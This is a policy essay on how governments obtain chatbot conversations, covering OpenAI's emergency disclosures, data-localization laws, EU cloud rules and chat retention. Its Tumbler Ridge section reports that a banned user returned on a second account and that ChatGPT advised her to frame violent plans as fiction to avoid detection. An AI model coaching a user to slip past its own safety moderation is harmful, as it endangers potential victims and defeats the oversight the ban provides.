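Criminals exploit emergency requests because a hurried employee, rather than a judge, decides whether to release the data. For example, a hacker might take over a police officer's email account, tell a company that a child will die within the hour, and ask for a user's details. The message comes from a real police address, and if the emergency is real, waiting for more proof could lead to a death. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to people who sent forged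 emergency requests. In November 2024, the FBI warned American companies that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government accounts, including foreign ones.

OpenAI accepts government requests only through a web portal that agencies sign in to, which makes requests harder to forge than they are by ordinary email. The portal helps less if a hacker has stolen an officer's login, and not at all if a real officer invents an emergency. For example, a family looking for a daughter who fled a forced marriage might persuade a local policeman to report her as suicidal. His identity would be genuine, and his request could contain everything OpenAI asks for.

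### Tumbler Ridge

A company can also contact the police on its own initiative. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for the "furtherance of violent activities". Employees then reviewed it. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which relays reporting by the BBC and the *Wall Street Journal*, says that about a dozen employees debated the case and some wanted to warn the authorities. Managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police.

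On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local school, and then herself.

OpenAI said it had considered reporting the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but had seen no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its test for contacting police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company added that reporting people too readily invades their privacy and can cause distress when police turn up unannounced. Both concerns are real, but later evidence about the chats makes the decision not to report look worse. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* cites a *Mother Jones* investigation which found that the shooter had discussed an attack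 on a well-known shopping mall.

She evaded the ban by using another account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), citing the *Mother Jones* investigation, reports that she told the chatbot about the ban and that it advised her to present violent ideas as fiction to avoid another one. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine's reporter asked whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

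After the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI contacted the RCMP with what it called information on the suspect "and their use of ChatGPT", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. It also wrote to Canada's AI minister, promising to strengthen its rules on contacting police and its detection of banned users who return. OpenAI has since said that it would report the banned account under the new rules. It now deals directly with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and has reviewed past cases. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, is reviewing OpenAI's practices.

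The direct line is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position in the California lawsuits over the shooting, where it has cited the Stored Communications Act as a reason to keep the chats sealed. If the Act covers ChatGPT, its literal wording allows OpenAI to give Canadian police a user's name, but in an emergency OpenAI may give the chats only to American authorities. Sending a summary wouldn't avoid this restriction, because the Act defines "contents" to include information about a message's meaning.

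British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, writes that the province accuses the company of failing to notify the authorities. Survivors and victims' families are also suing. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter.

Canada's government has proposed Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbot companies. The bill was still before Parliament in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). It would require companies to reduce the risk of harmful replies and have procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. It would probably apply to ChatGPT and Claude if, as Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* explains, users could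 treat them as a friend or therapist over repeated conversations.

In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) says the crisis procedure interrupts the conversation and directs the user to human help. That is much less intrusive than calling the police and might do more for a user who is thinking of suicide, but it would probably have done little to stop someone who had already learned to disguise her plans as fiction.

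### Strasbourg

Two months after the shooting, OpenAI made the opposite decision about a user in France. On 3 April 2026, a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to buy a Glock pistol to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service. An elite police unit arrested him a few hours later.

*Παρακολουθεί η OpenAI τις συζητήσεις μας με το ChatGPT;*, from the Greek news site Flash, which draws on French newspapers, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a user's message, and the FBI alerted Pharos, the French police platform for reports of illegal online content. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الشرطة الفرنسية توقف مستخدماً "جرّب" الذكاء الاصطناعي* says FBI investigators noticed the message themselves. The Greek version is more plausible, because OpenAI screens chats for threats and the FBI has no known means of watching them live. It also matches the case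 of the Brazilian man whose threat to his son reached the Brazilian police through the FBI.

Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case the next day. The Strasbourg prosecutor told *Le Parisien* that the man had simply asked ChatGPT a question. The man said he had wanted to test how closely AI companies watch their users. He had a history of mental illness, and the authorities committed him to a psychiatric hospital against his will.

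OpenAI told *Le Figaro* that it doesn't monitor everybody's conversations. Automated systems scan for signs of violence and pass worrying chats to a small team of trained reviewers, who can close the account. If the reviewers decide that a chat shows an imminent threat of serious harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the authorities.

EU law may have limited OpenAI's choice. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. If ChatGPT is one, OpenAI had to tell the French authorities, and telling the FBI was not enough.

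Anthropic has made similar reports. *Anthropic signale une menace à Claude, une femme arrêtée* (Nacer, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman after the company passed a conversation to the police. According to the sheriff, the woman said she used the AI as a diary. In December, Euronews' *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that police had raided a man's home over threats against Anthropic that he had typed to Claude. Anthropic probably supplied the information, since the threats were made on its own service.

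Lower thresholds would catch more people like Van Rootselaar and many more like the man in Strasbourg. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical service's 500 million users are planning a killing, and that its screening catches all of them but wrongly flags one user in 100,000. The police would receive 5,100 reports, 5,000 of them about people who were not planning a killing. Real screening would also miss some of the people who were.

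The harm from a mistaken report depends on where the user lives. The man in Strasbourg was detained, but French prosecutors dropped his case within a day. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed warns that cooperation between AI companies and security services could also expose dissidents and activists. OpenAI's test gives them some protection, because criticising a president isn't a threat of physical harm. But a gay man in Uganda might tell ChatGPT that he wants to kill a cousin who is blackmailing him over his sexuality. OpenAI would have good reason to report the threat, and a report detailed enough to protect the cousin might reveal to the police that the man is gay. OpenAI can't control what the FBI passes on once it has the information.

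### What the published counts leave out

Requests to OpenAI have grown quickly since it began publishing figures. It received 8 requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, about 18 times as many, but the number of people using ChatGPT also grew.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
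| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The numbers in brackets are requests that led OpenAI to disclose data. For 2026, the table gives only the number of requests received, and it omits the first half of 2025. One request can cover several people. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed data from 307 accounts in response to 146 non-content requests.

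Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering 8 accounts, and 20 requests for non-content data. It disclosed data in response to both content requests and 7 of the non-content requests. Governments also asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts while they sought legal authority to obtain the data. As of September 2026, the latest report Anthropic listed was for the second half of 2025.

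None of these OpenAI or Anthropic reports breaks the requests down by country, so a reader can't tell whether Egypt or Uganda has ever asked for a user's name, or what answer it got. Readers also can't see how often OpenAI uses its power to answer foreign orders directly. The published totals could look the same whether it had done so twice, for Denmark and Norway, or fifty times, for governments that jail their critics, though an at-risk user could worry a little less in the first case.

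Other technology companies publish more. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, breaks down requests by country. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, has separate headings in its *Transparency Report* for requests from police outside the United States, CLOUD Act requests and emergencies. Google separately counts requests for its business cloud customers' data that it can identify as coming through diplomatic channels. A small provider worried that reporting a single request from one country would alert a suspect could group countries by region or delay publication.

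The only legal duty to report by country that applies here is European, and it has produced no country breakdown so far. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* from OpenAI's Irish company states that it received no orders from member states under the Act in 2025. This covers only formal orders under Articles 9 and 10 to remove illegal content or provide information, so European police may still have requested chats by another route. Those requests would belong in OpenAI's worldwide totals, which don't identify the country.

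The tables count only requests that OpenAI receives, so they also exclude reports it makes without being asked, such as the Strasbourg referral. US law requires OpenAI to report suspected child abuse to an American clearing house, and OpenAI publishes the number of these reports. It made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests in the table for the same months. OpenAI could publish a similar total for threats of violence, along with the number of those reports that went abroad.

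### Company discretion without outside review

Discretion protects some users. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to 78 of the 224 non-content requests it received, and Anthropic disclosed nothing for 13 of 20. Some of those requests may have been faulty or concerned accounts that didn't exist. But a law that made American companies obey every foreign order would be much worse for a dissident than a policy that lets the companies refuse. A company can also ask questions that a judge in the user's own country might not dare to ask.

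Voluntary disclosure has a weakness, which is that nobody outside the company has to review its decision. If OpenAI gives a user's name to a foreign police force, the user may have no American statute to sue under, and a user who isn't notified can't complain. The company can also change its policy, and a government with power over its staff or sales can press it to disclose more. Christakis points out that the public knows almost nothing about the criteria for police referrals, their number or their error rate. Bruno also worries about secret thresholds, but he thinks requiring companies to report every disturbing chat would invade privacy and overwhelm the police.

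The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may also push companies to report more, because OpenAI faces claims from a province and many families for staying silent, while the man in Strasbourg would have trouble winning damages for a report that OpenAI made in good faith. An outside body could correct for this pressure by examining a sample of both reported and unreported cases. The Canadian review of OpenAI might become a model if its findings are public.

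Congress could close the larger gap, for names and IP addresses, by extending the ban on volunteering customer records to cover disclosures to foreign governments, except in emergencies. Foreign police would then need a treaty request or an executive agreement even to identify a user. That would add work to the already slow mutual legal assistance system and delay legitimate investigations of fraud and child abuse. A narrower rule could let providers answer orders from countries that meet human rights standards like those for an executive agreement, and require all other governments to go through the Justice Department.

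## Data-localization laws and the choice of storage country

A government that can't get chats from a foreign company may try to have them stored on its own territory. Data-localization laws require companies to store or process data inside a country. Governments usually defend these laws as protection from foreign surveillance, but the laws also put the data where local police and intelligence agencies can reach it. Some customers want local storage even where no law requires it, and OpenAI offers it to organisations in ten regions.

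### A local copy, an export ban, a residency offer and a local owner

People use "data sovereignty" for four arrangements that have quite different effects on who can read a chat.

| Arrangement | Who imposes it | Can the data also go abroad? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep a local copy | The state | Yes | Vietnam's rules for some foreign internet companies |
| Export ban | The state | No, or only under conditions | India's rule for payment records |
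| Residency offer | The provider, by contract | Partly, depending on the contract | OpenAI's European storage for business customers |
| Local-ownership rule | The state, often as a public buyer | Depends on the rule | France's SecNumCloud label |

A law requiring companies to keep a local copy of data gives the local government access without reducing anyone else's, since another copy can stay abroad, for example in the United States. An export ban can reduce foreign access, provided nobody abroad controls the company or can log in to its systems. A provider that promises a customer to store data in a particular country must still obey warrants. Ownership rules, unlike storage rules, address a foreign government's power over the company.

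### Russia, China, Vietnam and India

Since September 2015, companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data have had to record and store it in databases in Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 expressly forbids them to use foreign databases when they collect the data. They may send it abroad afterwards if they follow Russia's rules on transfers. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for breaking the storage rule and has fined Google and Apple. A separate 2016 law requires services that carry users' messages to keep the contents for up to six months and give them to security agencies on demand.

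The storage rule is broad enough to cover a chatbot aimed at Russians, because accounts and prompts contain personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered their chat services in Russia, so Russia has had little opportunity to apply the rule to them. Russians who use ChatGPT through a VPN are customers of a company with no staff or servers in Russia. DeepSeek is easier to use from Russia. It stores its chats in China, which appears to conflict with the rule if the service is aimed at Russians.

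China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids and banks, to keep personal and other important data in China. The Personal Information Protection Law extends this requirement to companies that handle large amounts of personal data. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment to export personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. Smaller exports have lighter requirements or none.

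These rules change little for DeepSeek or Doubao users in China, whose chats are already stored there. Foreign chatbots face another obstacle first, because China requires public AI services to register and can block foreign ones that don't comply. The export rules matter more to a multinational in Shanghai that wants its staff to send customer files to an American model.

A 2022 Vietnamese decree requires domestic companies to store users' data in the country. A foreign company in one of ten sectors, including social media and online chat, must do so only if someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law and the company has failed to cooperate with the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry can then order it to keep data in Vietnam for at least two years and open an office there. The decree covers account names, times of use, email and IP addresses, and phone numbers, which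 would identify an anonymous critic.

ChatGPT is available in Vietnam, but it isn't clear whether "online chat" includes conversations with a chatbot. In July 2026, a new Cybersecurity Law passed in December 2025 replaced the 2018 law on which the decree was based. Foreign companies' obligations now depend on the rules issued under the new law.

India does not generally require companies to keep personal data in the country. Since 2018, however, its central bank has required them to store payment records only in India, with limited exceptions for the foreign part of a transaction. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts them. Rules published in November 2025 let the government name types of data that companies must not send out of India if it has designated them for the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle. The ban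 could apply to ChatGPT if the government designated OpenAI and listed chat data. Most of the Act's duties are due to take effect in May 2027.

### Local offices and the Navalny app

Some laws require a company to have staff in the country. A Russian law of July 2021, which critics called a "hostage" law, required foreign websites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open a branch, office or subsidiary there by the start of 2022. If a company refused, Russia could ban its advertising, cut off payments, slow its service or block it.

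That September, Russia demanded that Google and Apple remove an app from their app stores, using the companies' local staff as leverage. Supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app to tell voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Both companies removed it on 17 September, the first day of the parliamentary election.

The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that agents had gone to the Moscow home of Google's top executive in Russia and given her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, and the agents found her there. The app was gone within hours. The newspaper reported that Apple's representative in Moscow faced a similar threat.

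Frightening the executives in Moscow was enough because their colleagues in California could remove the app. The same pressure could be used to obtain a user's chats. The American ban on disclosing contents, if it covers chatbots, would give a company a reason to refuse, but that ban would not apply to a user's name or IP address.

Democracies also want someone in the country they can hold responsible. India's 2021 internet rules require social media companies with more than five million Indian users to employ a compliance officer who lives in the country and can face prosecution. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X after the company closed its office there and failed to name a legal representative. X had said a judge was threatening to arrest its previous representative. The company eventually complied, and the service returned in October.

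A local representative can serve a harmless purpose, such as receiving court orders or complaints from cheated customers. The danger depends on what else the state may do to that person, and on whether a court can stop it. Chatbot companies often create this exposure even when no law requires a local representative. OpenAI and Anthropic announced Indian offices in 2025 because India is one of their largest markets.

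### Apple's Chinese iCloud

Apple's iCloud, which stores photos, messages, contacts and device backups, shows what can happen when an American company moves both its data and its operations to meet a localization law. Apple used to keep the encryption keys for Chinese accounts in the United States, so Chinese police had to go through the American legal system to get the contents.

On 28 February 2018, to comply with China's Cybersecurity Law, Apple handed the operation of iCloud in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The change applied to accounts registered in mainland China, so a Chinese citizen with an American account was not affected. The encryption keys for the affected accounts also moved to China, and new terms of service gave both companies access to the data.

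In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the arrangement also solved a legal problem for Apple. American law forbids Apple to give the contents of accounts to the Chinese authorities, but the authorities could now send their demands to a Chinese company that legally held the data. Apple told the newspaper that it controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. By Apple's figures, it gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud contents before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, and provided contents in nine cases in the three years after.

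Nine cases is a small number for a country with so many iPhones, and some may have involved ordinary crimes. The count may also omit demands sent directly to the Guizhou company. But disclosures clearly increased, and no American official or judge had to approve any of them.

### Does local storage protect citizens?

Supporters of localization usually argue that foreign governments get data because it is stored within their reach, that storing it at home prevents this, and that the home government is less dangerous to its own citizens than a foreign one.

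The storage country matters for some governments and some methods of access. Police without power over a company can still seize a server on their own soil, and an intelligence agency can tap a cable that crosses its territory. Balsillie Papers describes internet traffic between Canadian addresses that passes through American networks, which storing data in Canada doesn't prevent. But American investigators don't need the data to be in the United States, because a provider must produce whatever it controls. The German article *Cloud* reports that a University of Cologne opinion for Germany's interior ministry reached the same conclusion about data in European data centres.

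Storing data locally does not protect it from foreign orders if someone subject to those orders can still retrieve it. Canada's federal privacy commissioner has warned that data residency requirements alone "cannot guarantee protection from foreign legal processes". Local ownership may not be enough either. In the 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Miami, about $1.8 million for its delay in producing records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted disclosure. Balsillie Papers describes a similar risk for BCE, Canada's largest telecoms company, which bought an American internet provider in 2025.

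Local storage can still keep data out of a foreign government's reach if the operator has no business in that government's country, nobody there can access the data, and no second copy exists abroad. A law like Vietnam's, which requires companies to keep a local copy, does not by itself ensure any of these conditions.

The third step depends on the citizen and the country. A German engineer who discusses an unpatented design with a chatbot has more to fear from foreign intelligence than from the police in Stuttgart, and she could go to a German court if the German police demanded her chats. Local storage also helps German police investigate people who defraud her. The argument for local storage is even stronger for an official with state secrets.

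Storing chats in Russia puts a Russian who opposes the war in Ukraine at greater risk, because the Russian government has both the desire and the power to punish him. If an American company with no presence in Russia holds his chats, Russian police have to request the contents through mutual legal assistance. Local storage removes that obstacle, and the US government may still be able to obtain the chats.

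The third step is therefore the one to examine before any question about servers. If courts aren't independent, a law presented as protecting citizens from foreign spies can mainly expose them to their own government. Local storage is at worst an expensive and partial protection in countries where courts are independent and a person can challenge a demand.

### What OpenAI promises under "data residency"

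OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes two separate promises about location. "Data residency" covers where the company stores conversations, uploaded files, memories and custom chatbots, and their backups. "Inference residency" covers where its specialised chips run the model to produce an answer.

OpenAI promises to store data in a chosen location for new customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, and for eligible developers who build on its models. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* lists Europe, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. People with ordinary personal accounts can't choose a storage location. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises local inference only in Europe, the United States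 and the Emirates, and in the Emirates only for GPT-5.2.

Suppose a Berlin law firm chooses Europe for both storage and computation, and a lawyer uploads a contract to ChatGPT as a PDF. The stored file and the computation that writes the reply stay in Europe, but OpenAI may extract the PDF's text elsewhere. It may also keep the firm's billing details, its workspace name and the record of the lawyer's login outside Europe. If the lawyer asks ChatGPT to search the web or connect to another company's app, the information it sends falls under that company's terms.

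The promises cover where data is stored and don't limit what governments can demand. OpenAI still runs the service, so an American warrant could reach the contract stored in Europe if the American company controls the file, which it probably does. The records that may leave the region are mostly account data, which already has the least legal protection, so a residency agreement helps least with those records.

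Choosing a storage region can increase the risk of government access. If a university in Dubai picks storage in the Emirates, its students' chats move onto servers in a country that jails people for criticising its rulers. This could give the Emirati authorities another way to obtain the chats, through the data centre, although encryption might stop them from reading anything they seized. The students have no say in the university's choice.

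Developers have a better option in Europe. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* says the company handles their requests in the region and doesn't store the prompts and replies on its servers. This protects the chats mainly because OpenAI has no stored copy to hand over, though the developer's own app may still keep one.

OpenAI's American rivals make similar promises with the same weakness. In February 2025, Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary, which lets European customers of its main business services keep most of their data in the region. Four months later, it admitted to the French Senate that it could not rule out access by the American government. Google lets many business customers choose Europe for their stored files. Companies that want to run Anthropic's Claude in a particular region can buy it through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but this adds a second American company.

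### France looks at the owner

France concluded that storing data in Europe was not enough to protect it from foreign law. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a label called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its security standard. In 2022 the agency added rules meant to provide that protection. The provider must have its head office in the EU and keep its customers' data there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the company, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. A 2024 French law requires state bodies that use a private company's cloud service to protect especially sensitive data from access by non-EU governments.

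The rules restrict who owns and runs the service but allow it to use American technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's software and received the label in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to run a similar cloud on Microsoft's software. If the arrangement works as intended, Google supplies software but has no access to the customers' data, so an order served on Google in California would not obtain that data.

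S3NS protects data from an American warrant much better than a server in Frankfurt run by an American company, because it removes the American company's control over the data. But S3NS depends on Google for updates, and the American government could forbid Google to supply them. A malicious update could also expose the data, though SecNumCloud requires safeguards against that.

### The EU's four levels

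The EU may apply similar ideas across its member states. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, describes the proposal as an attempt to scale up concepts that France tested with SecNumCloud.

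The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the requirements. The right-hand column gives the share of government data that the Commission expects at each level. *Cloud* reports the figures for levels 1 to 3, and the level 4 figure is the remainder.

| Level | Location and staff | Foreign control of the provider | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, equipment and data in the EU; some support may come from abroad | Allowed; the provider assesses itself | 70% |
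| 2 | Staff and support also in the EU | Allowed if an audit confirms that the provider prevents foreign access | 20% |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Banned, except for countries the Commission approves | 9% |
| 4 | Staff are EU citizens; stricter cybersecurity certificate | Banned without exception, and foreigners may not control the software | About 1% |

Up to level 3, the buyer can agree to let data leave the EU. Auditors checking the ban on foreign control would look at all shareholders and at who can appoint directors or veto decisions. The provider would have to describe anyone with 5% or more of the shares or votes. From level 2 upwards, a European company with a foreign subsidiary would have to keep the two effectively separate, which is meant to prevent the problem the Bank of Nova Scotia faced.

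Even level 1, the lowest, has one rule about foreign law. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The annex names no country, but since 2021 China has required such reports within 48 hours. Chinese-owned clouds would therefore probably fail level 1, while American ones could pass.

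Level 2 is the hardest to reconcile with American law. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that the industry sees it as the turning point, because an American provider might have to substantially ring-fence its European business. Even then, an American court may decide that the parent controls its subsidiary's data. The provider would be safer if only the customer held the encryption keys.

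For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country if the EU considers its data protection adequate and its law meets conditions on government access, sanctions and trade. The United States currently has an adequacy decision, but it would have trouble meeting the other conditions because American companies must obey American sanctions and warrants even when these conflict with European law. A future Commission under trade pressure might interpret the conditions loosely, which is why many of the Act's critics watch this clause closely.

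The Act would cover a ministry that buys a chatbot as a cloud service, but it would not protect a citizen with a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's standard residency offer might not meet even level 1. That level requires both chats and metadata to stay in the EU unless the ministry agrees otherwise, and OpenAI may store metadata and login records elsewhere.

### Autonomy and its price

Supporters of European ownership rules point first to market share. The European Commission says that three non-European companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. At a DFRLab workshop, advocates of ownership rules argued that contracts and technical standards can't remove a company's duty to obey its home government. They considered European ownership necessary for legal independence and not protectionist in itself.

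They also worry that a foreign government could switch a service off. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked whether a ministry or hospital might be next after a court had been hit, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. Storing copies with a second provider helps protect against a cut-off but not against a secret demand for data.

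Opponents object mainly to the cost. Some participants in DFRLab's workshop said that applying ownership rules to ordinary cloud use would be expensive and reduce available capacity. Buyers might also swap dependence on American companies for dependence on European ones that can't yet match the American companies' scale. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, accepts that Europe has good reason to reduce its dependence but says the top levels risk "confusing sovereignty with insulation from the outside world". EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, finds that several EU groups support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

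The Commission expects its draft to require level 3 or 4 for only about a tenth of government data, so the cost objection has less force here than it would against a rule that covered every public website and staff calendar. A public body may also ignore the levels if no suitable service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. An authority that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so.

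Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. The expected shares support this argument, because an American-owned company could keep hosting the 70% of government data at level 1. A warrant in San Francisco could reach much of that data as easily as it does now. CISPE, the trade body for European cloud companies, warned that the Act would increase dependence on American technology, according to MLex's *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*. Audits and software inventories cost a small provider proportionally more than they cost Microsoft.

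The best case for the Act is therefore narrow. Police files, court records and asylum claims could seriously harm people if a foreign government read them, so it is reasonable to pay more to keep them with a company outside that government's power. The case for moving less sensitive data, such as a town's library catalogue, is weak.

The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal. The Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. They said the Commission's version risked "sovereignty washing" and asked for common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They would also extend the assessments to private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health, as techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by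 Rapporteurs* reports. The stricter levels would then apply only to the critical activity, not the whole company. If the Act passes, it will apply a year after it enters into force. The US government is already resisting such rules, which Rubio's cable to American diplomats targeted, among other things.

### Data embassies

A country can also store data abroad and ask the host state not to access it. Estonia did this first. It feared that an invasion or a large cyberattack could destroy its state records, so in 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies in a data centre there. Luxembourg agreed to treat the Estonian part of the centre much like an embassy, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter it without Estonia's permission. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

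The treaty works well because the guest state protects its own records, runs its own systems, and trusts the host. A commercial chatbot differs on all three counts, since its data belongs to private users in many countries, a company holds that data, and some of those users may have good reason to fear the host government.

Gulf states have tried to extend the idea to commercial data because they want to host data centres for foreign customers. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which data stored by customers from approved countries is subject to the law of the customer's own country. That country's courts can make orders about the data, and Bahrain helps enforce them.

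Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a broader draft, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. It describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub, which a foreign government would use for its own data under a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub, which a company would run under the law of a foreign state that had agreed to the arrangement.
- A virtual hub, in which a provider in Saudi Arabia would serve customers under a chosen foreign state's law, and Saudi courts could help enforce that state's orders.

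The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft late that year. The United Arab Emirates and France announced in February 2025 that they would explore "virtual data embassies" as part of a wider agreement on AI. The announcement was a statement of intent and did not include the detailed immunities of the Estonian treaty.

A host country's promise not to access data doesn't bind other countries. If an American company ran a French data embassy in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates might agree not to access the data, but an American court could still order the company to produce whatever it controlled. French users would also have to trust the Emirates to keep a promise that they couldn't easily enforce themselves.

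The guest country's citizens may gain nothing from a virtual hub. If Egypt had one in Saudi Arabia, Egyptian law would apply to the Egyptian chats stored there, and a Saudi court could help enforce an Egyptian order, so a gay man in Alexandria would be better off if his chats stayed in the United States.

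## Chats the provider does not keep or cannot read

An order can obtain only what the company still has. If OpenAI erased a chat last year, neither an American warrant nor a Ugandan one can produce it. The result is much the same if a company holds chats only in encrypted form and has no key. In both cases, the provider's home state no longer seems to matter.

A provider's location matters less when the provider does not keep chats or cannot read them. But a court can order a company to stop deleting chats, and a government can order it to remove encryption. These orders work only if the state has power over the company, so the provider's location can still determine whether a readable chat exists when someone asks for it.

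### How long a deleted chat lasts

When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase it from its systems. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) lists the company's usual retention periods and the products that a 2025 court order affected. The API in the table is the paid connection developers use to run OpenAI's models in their own apps.

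| Product | What OpenAI normally keeps | Did the 2025 order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| Enterprise and Edu accounts | Chats for as long as the organisation chooses, then up to 30 days | No |
| Ordinary API | Logs of prompts and replies for up to 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No prompts or replies | No |

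Zero data retention gives the most protection, but OpenAI offers it only to business customers. It covers only what people write, so OpenAI still knows who the customer is and how they pay.

Ordinary users can choose a "temporary" or "incognito" chat instead. Christakis found that these modes generally keep a chat out of the user's history, the service's memory and the training data. The provider still stores it briefly to check for abuse.

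Providers can keep copies that employees have reviewed for much longer, in some cases for three years after the user deletes the original. They may keep automated safety scores for seven years. The scores don't include the text of the chat, but a high score for violence on a named account could still interest the police. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company stores them for five years instead of 30 days, unless the user deletes them.

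Short retention offers little protection against police who act quickly. If a preservation request arrives within the 30 days, the provider must keep its copy while investigators apply for a warrant. Deletion also doesn't protect future chats. Even with zero retention, OpenAI's servers handle the text in readable form while the model answers, so a wiretap order could in principle make the company capture it.

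### The New York Times case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and courts later combined the case with similar lawsuits. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Wang also refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to defend his privacy.

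For its first months, the American judge's order applied to users everywhere, though the dispute was between American companies. A German who deleted a chat that June generally had a right to erasure under the GDPR, but OpenAI kept the chat under the order. Asked whether this broke European law, Lightcap wrote that the company was complying because it had to follow the law.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the EEA, Switzerland or Britain. The exception depends on where the request came from, regardless of the user's nationality, so it does not cover a German who was working in Kampala.

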